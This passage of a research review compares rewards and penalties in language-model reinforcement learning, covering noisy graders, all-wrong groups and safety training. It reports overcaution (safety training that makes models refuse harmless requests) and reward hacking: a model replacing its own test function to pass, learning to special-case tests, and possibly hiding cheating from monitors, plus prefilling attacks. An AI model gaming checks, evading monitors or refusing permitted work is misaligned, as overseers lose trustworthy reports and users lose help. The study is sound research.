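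A fixed weight also treats a slightly old mistake and a long-abandoned one alike. In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Huawei designed an adaptive weight for systems that generate rollouts and train on them at the same time. They wanted to avoid storing each token's old probability, which clipping and DeepSeek's rule both require. Without that information, an old mistake can dominate the loss, even when the advantages are balanced. For example, if a correct rollout and a wrong one have advantages of +1 and −1, and the current model gives each token of the correct one a probability of 90% and each token of the wrong one 10%, their average negative log-probabilities are 0.105 and 2.30. The wrong rollout therefore contributes 22 times as much to the loss.

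ASymPO divides each rollout's loss by its own average negative log-probability, treating that number as a constant when it computes the update. Liu and colleagues prove that the positive and negative parts of the loss then cancel exactly, but the updates can still be unbalanced because they depend on the size of the gradient, not of the loss. In the example, the penalty changes a token's score by 0.9 and the reward by 0.1. After the division, these become 0.39 and 0.95. ASymPO therefore gives the reward more influence than the penalty here, which may be why it helps. Liu and colleagues also tried a fixed weight below 1 on penalties, much as in REDI, and found that this alone made training substantially more stable.

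*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* keeps the old probabilities and uses them differently for good and bad examples. It too reports stable training on stored data.

### When every rollout fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout is wrong. Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, argue that this wastes the hardest problems. Their method adds an imaginary perfect rollout when it calculates the group's average and standard deviation. For a group of eight, its formula gives these advantages:

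| Correct rollouts out of 8 | GRPO: correct / wrong | NGRPO: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / −0.35 |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +1.87 / −0.53 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.89 / −1.12 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.35 / −2.83 |

The advantages now add up to less than zero in every group with a failure, which pushes the model to try other answers but can also destabilise it. Nan and colleagues therefore clip penalties sooner than rewards, at 16% for penalties and 24% for rewards. They had seen a training run collapse with Zhu and colleagues' fixed values of +0.1 for a correct rollout and −1 for a wrong one. Those values penalise an all-wrong group almost three times as heavily as NGRPO does.

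Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 10.9% of AIME 2025 problems on a single try after training with NGRPO, compared with 10.0% after training with either GRPO or DAPO (which discards all-wrong groups). With 256 tries per problem, it solved 18 of the 30 problems after NGRPO and 16 after either of the others. On MATH, NGRPO's single-try lead over each was less than one percentage point. The gains are small and may not all come from training on all-wrong groups, because NGRPO also increases the penalties in mixed groups and changes the clipping.

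Several other results favour discarding. In Xiong and colleagues' ablation, dropping all-wrong groups gave REINFORCE its largest improvement, and *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that leaving out groups with identical rewards stabilises GRPO. When DeepSeek built artificial tasks for training DeepSeek-V3.2 to use tools, it filtered even earlier, keeping only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 tries.

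The sensible choice depends on why the group failed. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all eight attempts in 43% of groups. At that success rate, a mild penalty on the usual mistakes is enough to make correct answers noticeably more likely. Drawing more rollouts would also work, since only 3% of groups of 32 would contain no success. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a similar recommendation, to spend more rollouts on problems with low success rates, but does not test it for lack of computing power.

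If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, 97% of groups of 32 attempts will be all wrong, and penalising them will mostly move probability from one mistake to another. It is better to discard these groups and return to the problem once the model has improved on easier ones.

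## What if the grader makes mistakes?

Penalties can damage a model even when every grade is right, and graders also make mistakes. If a unit test is correct, a program that fails it has a bug, but a program that passes may still fail on untested inputs. A grader's rejections can therefore be far more reliable than its acceptances. For other graders, the reverse can be true. This affects the choice of training method, because rewards rely on the grader's acceptances and penalties rely on its rejections.

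A false acceptance is a bad output that the grader passes, and a false rejection is a good output that it fails.

### Which verdicts are reliable?

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of graders' errors. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of those used an unexpected language, format or notation.

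Unit tests and language-model judges tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. But the type of grader doesn't determine the direction of its errors. When a language model wrote the tests for software repairs, 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the correct patch.

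Reliability also depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose a grader misjudges 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones:

| Model's success rate | Accepted answers that are wrong | Rejected answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

The same grader gives mostly mistaken rewards on very hard problems and mostly mistaken penalties on very easy ones. GRPO makes the mistaken penalties worse, because it penalises most heavily on easy problems.

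### What each mistake does to training

Suppose a model writes four kinds of program for a task, and the grader misjudges two of them. The last column shows the average change in each program's score, calculated as in the earlier examples.

| Program | Probability | Positive-only training | Negative-only training | Average score change with either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 20% | rewards it | ignores it | +0.14 |
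| Correct, rejected | 10% | ignores it | penalises it | −0.03 |
| Wrong, accepted | 10% | rewards it | ignores it | +0.07 |
| Wrong, rejected | 60% | ignores it | penalises it | −0.18 |

On average, the grader's mistakes have the same effect under positive-only, negative-only and full training. Positive-only training rewards false acceptances (wrong programs that pass), negative-only training penalises false rejections (correct programs that fail), and full training does both. But negative-only training also makes the model more likely to write the wrong programs that pass, because penalising rejected programs moves probability towards accepted ones. Similarly, positive-only training makes the model less likely to write the correct programs that fail, because rewarding accepted programs moves probability away from rejected ones.

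Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use this equality to study when a model's rewards rise while its real performance falls. They also prove that developers cannot tell which accepted outputs are wrong from even a complete training record. If the second accepted program in the table were correct and the first wrong, instead of the reverse, the grades and updates would be identical. So an adjustment based only on the grader's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer false acceptances without also risking correct outputs. Developers need additional information, such as a careful audit of some accepted outputs.

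The choice of signal can still matter when samples are few. If the model writes the wrong program that passes, one reward raises that program's score by 0.9, whereas a penalty on the wrong program that fails raises it by only 0.1. Positive-only training is therefore more likely to settle early on a wrong program that the grader accepts. Negative-only training has the opposite weakness, since one penalty lowers the score of the correct but rejected program by 0.9.

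### Penalising only what the grader rejects

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, designed a method for graders whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not. They call this situation one-sided verifiability, and tested it with three kinds of grader:

- For programming problems, the grader ran only the few public tests that come with each problem. A much larger set of tests then measured whether the solution was really correct.
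- For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it checked that the answer had the right format and used permitted values, but ignored the clues.
- For OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the model being trained looked for errors in its own solutions.

Before training, between 20% and 78% of accepted solutions were wrong, depending on the model and the test set. At least 95.8% of rejected solutions really were wrong. These are the figures for Qwen3-4B, in percent:

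| Test set | Accepted solutions that were wrong | Rejected solutions that were wrong | Wrong solutions that the grader caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 20.7 | 100 | 91.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.0 | 100 | 89.2 |
| TACO | 64.5 | 100 | 87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 73.0 | 100 | 34.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.3 | 95.8 | 12.5 |

The figures of 100% follow from the design, because a solution that fails a public test also fails the larger set that contains it.

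Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) penalises rejected rollouts and gives accepted ones no reward. It uses the NPO loss, which weakens a penalty as the output becomes less likely. It also multiplies each penalty by the share of the group that the grader accepted. In a group of 16, each rejected rollout gets a weight of 0.25 if 12 are rejected and 0.75 if four are rejected, so the total weight is 3 in both cases. If the grader rejects all 16, NOPO makes no update, because no rollout in the group shows that the model can do better.

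That weight is also the group's average reward, which GRPO uses as its baseline. NOPO is therefore close to the part of GRPO that penalises bad outputs, except that it uses the NPO loss.

Xu and colleagues compared it with GRPO and with Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps a tenth of the usual reward. The scores are pass@16, averaged over the five test sets and judged by the more complete checks:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
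|---|---|---|
| None | 46.85 | 44.94 |
| GRPO | 48.93 | 48.27 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 50.69 | 48.84 |
| NOPO | 52.86 | 52.13 |

The group weight contributed to this result. Without it, the larger model averaged 49.35.

These models were tested on the same problems they trained on, although training used only the incomplete grades. But the gains carried over to new problems. The smaller model averaged 23.7 on three other programming sets before training, 29.5 after training on CodeContests with NOPO, and 23.3 after training on it with GRPO.

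Reliable rejections are of limited use when a grader makes few of them. NOPO helped least on OlympiadBench, where the grader caught only 9% to 13% of wrong solutions, so the method had little to penalise. It scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points lower with the larger one.

### Does NOPO work because it ignores false acceptances?

On CodeContests, the share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose under GRPO but fell from 20.7% to 16.6% under NOPO. This supports the idea that rewards had been reinforcing wrong solutions that the grader had accepted.

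But NOPO's lead over GRPO did not grow with the share of false acceptances. For the smaller model, the lead was 6.7 points on CodeContests, where that share was lowest, and 3.6 points on TACO, where it was about three times as high. Zhu and colleagues found that negative-only training beat GRPO when the model had many tries at each problem, even though a verifier checked answers against known solutions. Part of NOPO's lead therefore probably comes from the usual benefit of preserving variety in the model's answers.

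GRPO gave much better single answers than NOPO despite its faulty rewards. With one try per problem on CodeContests, the smaller model solved 37.2% of problems after GRPO, 26.9% after NOPO and 25.0% before training. With 512 tries, however, it solved 67.0% after NOPO and 48.5% after GRPO.

An incomplete grader also makes a high pass@16 harder to use. Public tests would help pick out a correct solution on CodeContests, where most accepted solutions are correct, but they would be unreliable on TACO.

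Penalties may also destabilise the model. Xu and colleagues watched for entropy growing out of control in the methods dominated by penalties, and tested the last version saved before that happened.

### When the grader rejects good answers

A rule-based mathematics checker has the opposite fault. The answers it accepts are nearly always correct, but it also rejects many correct answers. If training had penalised all 226,000 rejected answers in the audit, more than a third of the penalties would have gone to correct answers.

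With such a checker, positive-only training would avoid directly penalising the correct answers that it rejects. But as the example of the four programs shows, those answers would still lose probability on average to the ones that the checker accepts. The model would learn to write answers in the accepted format, which is harmless if the format is only a convention, but a more serious problem if the checker rejects a whole method of solution.

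Correcting the grades addresses the cause. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a system in which a small language model rechecks answers rejected by a fast rule-based checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, methods of this kind improved accuracy by about one to three points. One added only 6% to the time per training step. However, the second grader can also wrongly accept answers, and studies rarely report how often this happens.

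### Random mistakes and predictable ones

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked how much random error training can tolerate. They measure a grader's usefulness by

$$J = 1-\text{false acceptance rate}-\text{false rejection rate}$$

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. J is therefore how much more often the grader accepts a correct answer than a wrong one. If J is positive, the average update still favours correct answers, but more weakly. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Python problems and randomly changing some verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

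| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved even when the grader rejected 70% of correct answers. False acceptances did slightly more harm than false rejections at the same J, but GRPO's normalisation may explain part of the difference. If the model had a 12.8% chance of solving each problem, the average update for groups of eight answers would be about a quarter larger with only false rejections than with only false acceptances.

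Other results don't consistently show whether false rejections or false acceptances do more harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score was 0.896 with a false-rejection rate of 50% and a false-acceptance rate of 5%, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. When the lower rate was 15% instead of 5%, the best score was 0.860 with false rejections at the higher rate and 0.886 with false acceptances at the higher rate. Each score comes from a single random seed.

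Real graders' mistakes often follow a pattern, which a model can learn. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such patterns in a checker for decimal arithmetic and trained small models with DAPO. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the models learned to avoid the mark, and training was merely slower. When it accepted any answer close to the right one, by about step 50 almost every answer passed and the models stopped improving.

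The worst result came from a checker that accepted any output containing the word "python". The model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that it ended up solving 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under correct grading. When the checker looked for "Certainly" instead, the model mostly kept its correct reasoning and reached 64.3%. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, because a rare mistake can become common once training rewards it.

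### Should training drop a cheating output or penalise it?

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. If developers can detect some of it, they can discard the flagged outputs or penalise them. Aria Wong compared these two approaches in *Steering RL Training* (2025), using GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems.

A loophole in the training software let a program replace the function that was supposed to test it. The model almost never tried this before training, but afterwards it cheated in 79% of its answers. Wong then added a monitor that flagged cheating. One version of the training left flagged answers out of the update, while the other subtracted from their reward as much as a correct answer earns. Both versions still penalised ordinary wrong answers, so the experiment tests how to treat detected cheating, not whether training needs penalties at all.

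With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced the cheating rate to about 0% and dropping reduced it to 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised Wong.

Even when the monitor detected all cheating, dropping the cheating programs from training did not stop the model from replacing the testing function more often. Some programs replaced the function but also solved the problem correctly, so the monitor did not count them as cheating and training rewarded them. Penalising the programs that did cheat also made the model less likely to replace the function.

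The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. Across equal numbers of runs, hacking rose above 20% in four with dropping and one with penalties. One monitor, a language-model judge, was right about half the time during training but caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, whereas the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs with dropping.

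Dropping flagged rollouts also shrinks the batch. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of the rollouts, and the cheating ones it missed then had a large influence on each update.

When the monitor wrongly flagged honest work, penalising flagged rollouts did more harm than dropping them. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with dropping solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties. Dropping an honest rollout wastes it, but penalising one can discourage good programming.

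A penalty can also be too small. Suppose a successful cheat earns 1, a flagged cheat earns 0, and the monitor catches 90% of cheats. Cheating then earns 0.1 on average. If honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, cheating earns more, so training reinforces it despite the penalties. Doubling the penalty, so that a flagged cheat earns −1, would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.8.

Penalties from an imperfect detector may also teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* documents this risk in similar experiments.

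### Learning to cheat from honest examples

Training only on outputs without cheating doesn't always prevent it either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the tests shown was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to treat that case specially. The prompt encouraged the model to do this, and it did so 28% of the time.

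Researchers kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and trained a model to imitate them. When the training examples included the original prompt, which encouraged cheating, the model cheated less. When the examples left out that encouragement, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind, even though every solution it had imitated was honest.

This probably happened because the examples contained the model's reasoning as well as its final program. In half of them the model mentioned the tests, and in 32% it said it intended to pass them. Imitation reinforces every token, so the model learned to think about passing the tests even when nobody had asked it to. The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, as well as GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often from the start, cheated less. For every model, leaving out the encouragement led to more cheating than keeping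 it.

Azarbal and colleagues don't think this effect explains cheating by leading models. It depended on changing the prompt between sampling and training, and when the prompt stayed the same, positive-only training reduced cheating. The researchers did not test whether penalising the discarded solutions would have prevented the increase in cheating. A penalty might have helped if reasoning about the tests was more common in the dishonest solutions than in the honest ones, but a grader that looks only at the final program would still have approved the honest solutions that contained such reasoning.

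## Does penalising harmful outputs make a model safer?

Most of the experiments described so far measured how often a model was right. For harmful outputs, a good average isn't enough. A model that responds to one in a million requests with something seriously harmful will do so about 1,000 times in a billion requests. People who word requests to draw out harmful answers can make the rate much higher.

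### Failures that training never sees

Ordinary reinforcement learning can penalise an output only after sampling it. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in a million and a training run draws 100,000 rollouts. The chance that the output appears at least once is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

About nine in ten such runs would therefore never penalise it. The developers would need about three million rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

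The problem gets worse as training succeeds. For a model with one good answer and one harmful answer, the average REINFORCE update takes almost ten times as many rollouts to cut the harmful answer from 1% to 0.1% as from 10% to 1%, because the model gives that answer less and less often.

Positive-only training has the same difficulty because its average update is the same. Rewarding the good answer barely lowers the score of such a rare output.

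In a real model, penalising one harmful output also affects similar ones, so training may suppress some outputs that it never samples. But developers can't count on this to suppress an unusual failure.

### Searching for bad outputs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find the outputs that the first one has nearly stopped producing. Their method, RePULSe, then penalises those outputs. It changes the first model's parameters in the direction

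$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary REINFORCE. The second is a pure penalty, with strength α, on outputs drawn from a different distribution:

$$\sigma(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r}$$

This distribution favours outputs with low rewards and outputs that the model is still relatively likely to give. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of one in a million and a reward of −5, while every other output has a reward of +5. The harmful output then makes up about 2% of σ when β = 1 and 99.8% when β = 2.

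Nobody can sample from σ directly, so the second model learns to approximate it, and RePULSe reweights that model's samples to correct for the remaining difference. Zhao and colleagues train the second model with an objective that encourages it to cover many kinds of bad output rather than concentrate on one.

They first tried a different penalty, which applied REINFORCE to the bad samples with those samples' average reward as the baseline. This rewarded bad outputs that scored above that average, and the first model quickly learned to produce them.

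### Does the search help?

The first test used DistilGPT2, a very small model, with a single prompt and outputs of at most two tokens. These limits let the researchers calculate the total probability of outputs containing words from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and REINFORCE reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

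Zhao and colleagues then trained a 135-million-parameter model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, some of them hostile. A reward model scored the outputs, and those that scored below a very low threshold counted as bad. They compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, REINFORCE with extra-low rewards for bad outputs, and a version of RePULSe that drew its bad samples from the model itself.

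RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad outputs. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only where bad outputs were already rare. Because RePULSe also beat the version without a second model, the gain seems to come from finding the bad outputs, not just from penalising them more.

RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated attack better. The attack searched for text to add to each of ten prompts and counted as successful if any of 1,000 outputs was bad. Ten prompts are too few to conclude much about hostile prompts in general.

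The search roughly doubles the computation needed for each step, because both models have to generate samples. The main comparison allowed every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the first model. It still did better than the ordinary methods when they had little left to learn. But when a weaker restraint on the model let them keep improving, four passes through the data with ordinary training did much better than two with RePULSe.

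These tests can't show what happens to failures as rare as one in a million. The researchers tested each trained copy of the smaller model on 50,000 outputs, and a failure that rare would appear in only about 5% of such tests. They also used the same reward model to score outputs during training and to identify bad outputs in the tests, so any harm it missed was neither penalised nor counted.

Training a model to find harmful outputs also carries a risk. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable version could do serious damage if someone stole or released it.

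Developers can instead look for prompts that make bad outputs common. An output that almost never follows an ordinary request may often follow a hostile one, and training can then sample and penalise it as usual. Developers can also combine the two approaches by having the second model search for bad outputs to hostile prompts.

### Learning from answers that people rejected

Developers can also use harmful answers that people have already identified. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, did this because the preferred answers in their safety data were often little better than the rejected ones, and some were toxic. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), discards the preferred answers and uses the model's own answers instead:

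$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathrm{mean}_i\,\log\rho(y_i)-\alpha\log\rho(y_r)\Big)$$

Here σ is the function from the DPO loss, and ρ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, as in NPO. The rejected answer is y_r, and the mean is over the model's own answers y_i, of which there are 11 in the main experiments. D²O is therefore close to DPO, but it replaces the single chosen answer with an average over many answers.

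Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter model, was trained on about 14,000 prompts. A reward model scored harmfulness, where lower is better, and MMLU measured general knowledge.

| Training | Answers it raises | Answers it lowers | Harmfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.36 | 38.6 |
| Imitation | people's preferred | – | −0.35 | 33.2 |
| DPO | people's preferred | people's rejected | −1.02 | 38.6 |
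| Imitation | model's own | – | −1.44 | 27.0 |
| DPO | model's own | people's rejected | −2.97 | 38.6 |
| D²O | model's own | people's rejected | −4.27 | 38.7 |
| Gradient ascent | – | people's rejected | 1.21 | 38.6 |

Adding rejected answers to good ones from either source reduced harmfulness and avoided the loss of knowledge that came with imitation. The rejected answers may not fully explain the knowledge scores, because DPO, unlike plain imitation, also keeps the model close to its starting point.

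Penalties alone did poorly. Duan and colleagues attribute the gradient-ascent result to catastrophic unlearning, but the trained model's harmfulness and MMLU scores look more like those of a model that had hardly changed. Without the model's own answers, D²O has a loss like that of NPO, the gentler penalty used in unlearning, and it reduced harmfulness only to −0.91.

The model's own answers also had to be good. Duan and colleagues generated them with instructions that included moral guidance. Without those instructions, harmfulness fell only to 1.09. D²O therefore needed a model that could write acceptable answers when told to, though it needed no human examples of good answers. D²O also lowered the model's helpfulness, as measured by a second reward model.

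### Good demonstrations or penalties?

More recent work starts with models that can already refuse harmful requests. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* offers a direct look at what preference training adds. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) first fine-tuned a model on good demonstrations of reasoning about safety policies, then continued with DPO. The first three rows give the percentage of safe responses, and the last gives accuracy on harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse:

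| Test | Demonstrations only | With DPO added |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| WildChat | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| StrongREJECT, hostile prompts | 94.0 | 94.9 |
| Harmless requests | 91.8 | 80.7 |

On WildChat, unsafe responses fell by more than half, but errors on harmless requests rose from about 8% to 19%. Another way of choosing the training pairs raised safety to 100% but lowered accuracy on harmless requests to 51.8%. Under hostile prompts, DPO gained less than one point.

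How much demonstrations help depends on how well they suit the model. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned two models on STAR-1, a set of safety demonstrations written by DeepSeek-R1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average safety score rose by 0.39 for a model that had earlier learned from DeepSeek-R1, but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite model, which had a different background. Two other sets of demonstrations helped the first model little or made it worse in some categories.

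Jia and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved safety more consistently and preserved reasoning better. Their method, REINFORCE++, penalises below-average responses but also trains on fresh responses from the model itself, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. In earlier experiments on other tasks, fresh responses alone accounted for much of the difference, including nearly all of the reduction in forgetting.

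*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a more closely matched comparison. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with further demonstrations, DPO or GRPO. Each run started from the same partly trained model and used the same prompts and amount of computation. For the demonstrations, DeepSeek-R1 wrote eight responses per prompt, matching the number of rollouts in GRPO.

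GRPO gave the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It also made the model more robust to automated attacks than training on demonstrations did. This is good evidence for reinforcement learning as a whole, but the demonstrations came from another model, so the comparison again changes both the penalties and the source of the responses. Separating the two would require an experiment, missing here, that trains the model to imitate its own freshly generated safe responses.

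DPO can provide strong protection, but later training can weaken it. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared DPO with methods that steer a model's internal representations. DPO had the lowest attack success rates on two kinds of hostile prompt, even after fine-tuning on harmless data. But that fine-tuning raised its average attack success rate by 27 percentage points, the largest increase of any method. Before the fine-tuning, DPO had an over-refusal rate of 0.277, close to the highest in the comparison.

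### Why safety training leads to refusing everything

Kim and colleagues saw an extreme form of over-refusal when they trained only on harmful prompts. Their grader gave full marks to any response with a low enough harmfulness score, so a blank or irrelevant response would score as well as a thoughtful refusal. The reward soon reached its maximum, responses became short, and the model began refusing harmless requests.

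Rewarding only the safe responses would also have reinforced indiscriminate refusal, because refusing was an easy way to get the maximum score, so penalties aren't the specific cause. The training needed to include some incentive to answer.

The researchers therefore added ordinary requests and requests that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A separate reward model graded responses to these requests for helpfulness, so GRPO could penalise unnecessary refusals the same way it penalised harmful answers. This resembles the earlier case of wrong answers and abstentions, where the result depended on how the grader ranked the options.

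### Completing what safety training started

Some attacks work by starting the model's answer with text that seems to comply with a harmful request. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so when the attack supplies those tokens, the model may continue as if it had never had the training.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute this to weaker training signals later in the response, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. To locate the problem, they compare a safety-trained model with the pretrained model it came from. They call a token base-favoured if the pretrained model gives it a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. At each position in a harmful answer, they take the 100 tokens with the largest difference in score and penalise the square of those scores.

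The fixed harmful answers get around the sampling problem, since the model doesn't have to produce them itself. At the same time, the model learns to match a teacher whose scores are

$$z_{\text{teacher}}=1.2\,z_{\text{safe}}-0.2\,z_{\text{pretrained}}$$

For most models, the attack became much less successful, and general knowledge hardly changed. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
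|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1 | 14.8 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1 | 16.4 | 73.0 | 72.7 |

The definition of base-favoured tokens doesn't quite support Bach and colleagues' description of them as places where safety training was incomplete. A token is base-favoured if the pretrained model gives it a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, which means later training has already made it less likely. Any two models with different probabilities will also have some base-favoured tokens, and here most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

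A simpler reading is that the method exaggerates whatever safety training had already changed. The teacher's formula is equivalent to the safe model's scores plus 0.2 times their difference from the pretrained model's scores. If so, the attack results are still useful, but they don't show that the method worked by penalising particular leftover tokens.

Training on good examples alone may work nearly as well. Bach and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B with an earlier method that trains the model to imitate answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The same attack succeeded 0.8% of the time after this training, compared with 0.5% for their own method. An attack that searches for text to add to the prompt succeeded 51% of the time on the original model, 1.6% with the earlier method and 0.4% with theirs.

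The tests of knowledge and reasoning would not reveal whether either method made the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Are prohibitions easier to specify than preferences?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, gives a general reason to expect negative feedback to work well. Which response is better depends on who is asking, what they know and what they want, and these factors affect each other. A finite set of comparisons can't capture all of this, so a model may instead learn something that merely correlates with good ratings, such as agreeing with the user.

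Cheng argues that prohibitions are different because people can check whether a response breaks one without knowing what the best response would be. For example, a response either contains malware or doesn't. Each new prohibition only removes responses, so after enough of them, nearly everything left should be acceptable, and the model can use its existing knowledge to choose among what remains. Cheng draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming examples can prove it.

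This argument has some support. Duan and colleagues found people's rejections more useful than their preferences, and recognising many serious harms is easier than describing an ideal answer. But the argument also has several weaknesses.

A list of prohibitions covers only harms that somebody thought to include. Broad rules such as "do not help people commit violence" cover more, but how they apply depends on context, as it does with preferences. For example, a nurse may need to know what dose of a medicine is dangerous, but it may be wrong to tell a person in crisis. The model is also trained on particular rejected outputs rather than the rule itself, so penalising one output makes others less likely only to the extent that the model generalises from it.

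The shrinking set of permitted responses may not include any useful ones. A model could refuse every request without breaking any of the prohibitions Cheng lists, and Kim and colleagues' early runs moved towards this behaviour. Developers could add a prohibition on unnecessary refusals, but it would sometimes conflict with the others, and someone would then have to decide which matters more. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive feedback, and proposes prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

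Cheng also relies on the model having good alternatives. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than the paper implies. It cites D²O as learning only from rejected answers, but D²O did much worse without the model's own good answers. It also cites Zhu and colleagues' success with negative-only training in mathematics, but models learned nothing from such training on logic puzzles they could rarely solve.

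*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) shows that a model's pretraining can affect how much later training reduces its refusals of harmful requests. It compared pairs of models, one trained on a web mix and the other on a safety mix in the last stretch of pretraining. In one pair, safety scores were closely matched after fine-tuning, but the same DPO training then reduced refusals more in the web version. A developer who tested only the fine-tuned models would have had little warning of this difference. Reinforcement learning on Countdown number puzzles had a similar effect, cutting refusals by 18.2 percentage points in the web version and 10.5 in the safety version.

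Even if prohibitions are easier to specify, that doesn't mean training should use penalties. Cheng treats Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, as a success for negative constraints. But in part of that method, a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles about what to avoid. Developers can then train a model to imitate the revised responses, which makes good responses more likely without directly penalising bad ones.

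### Rewarding beneficial traits

Researchers at OpenAI have tried describing good behaviour instead. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), they chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model wrote conversations that tested these traits in fields such as health, law and engineering. They then replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained for the same length of time on only the usual data.

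The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another run, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

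That is awkward for the view that safety comes mainly from listing prohibitions, because the training improved behaviour in situations it didn't cover.

The effects also held up fairly well when a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the new model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the new model hadn't simply become harder to direct.

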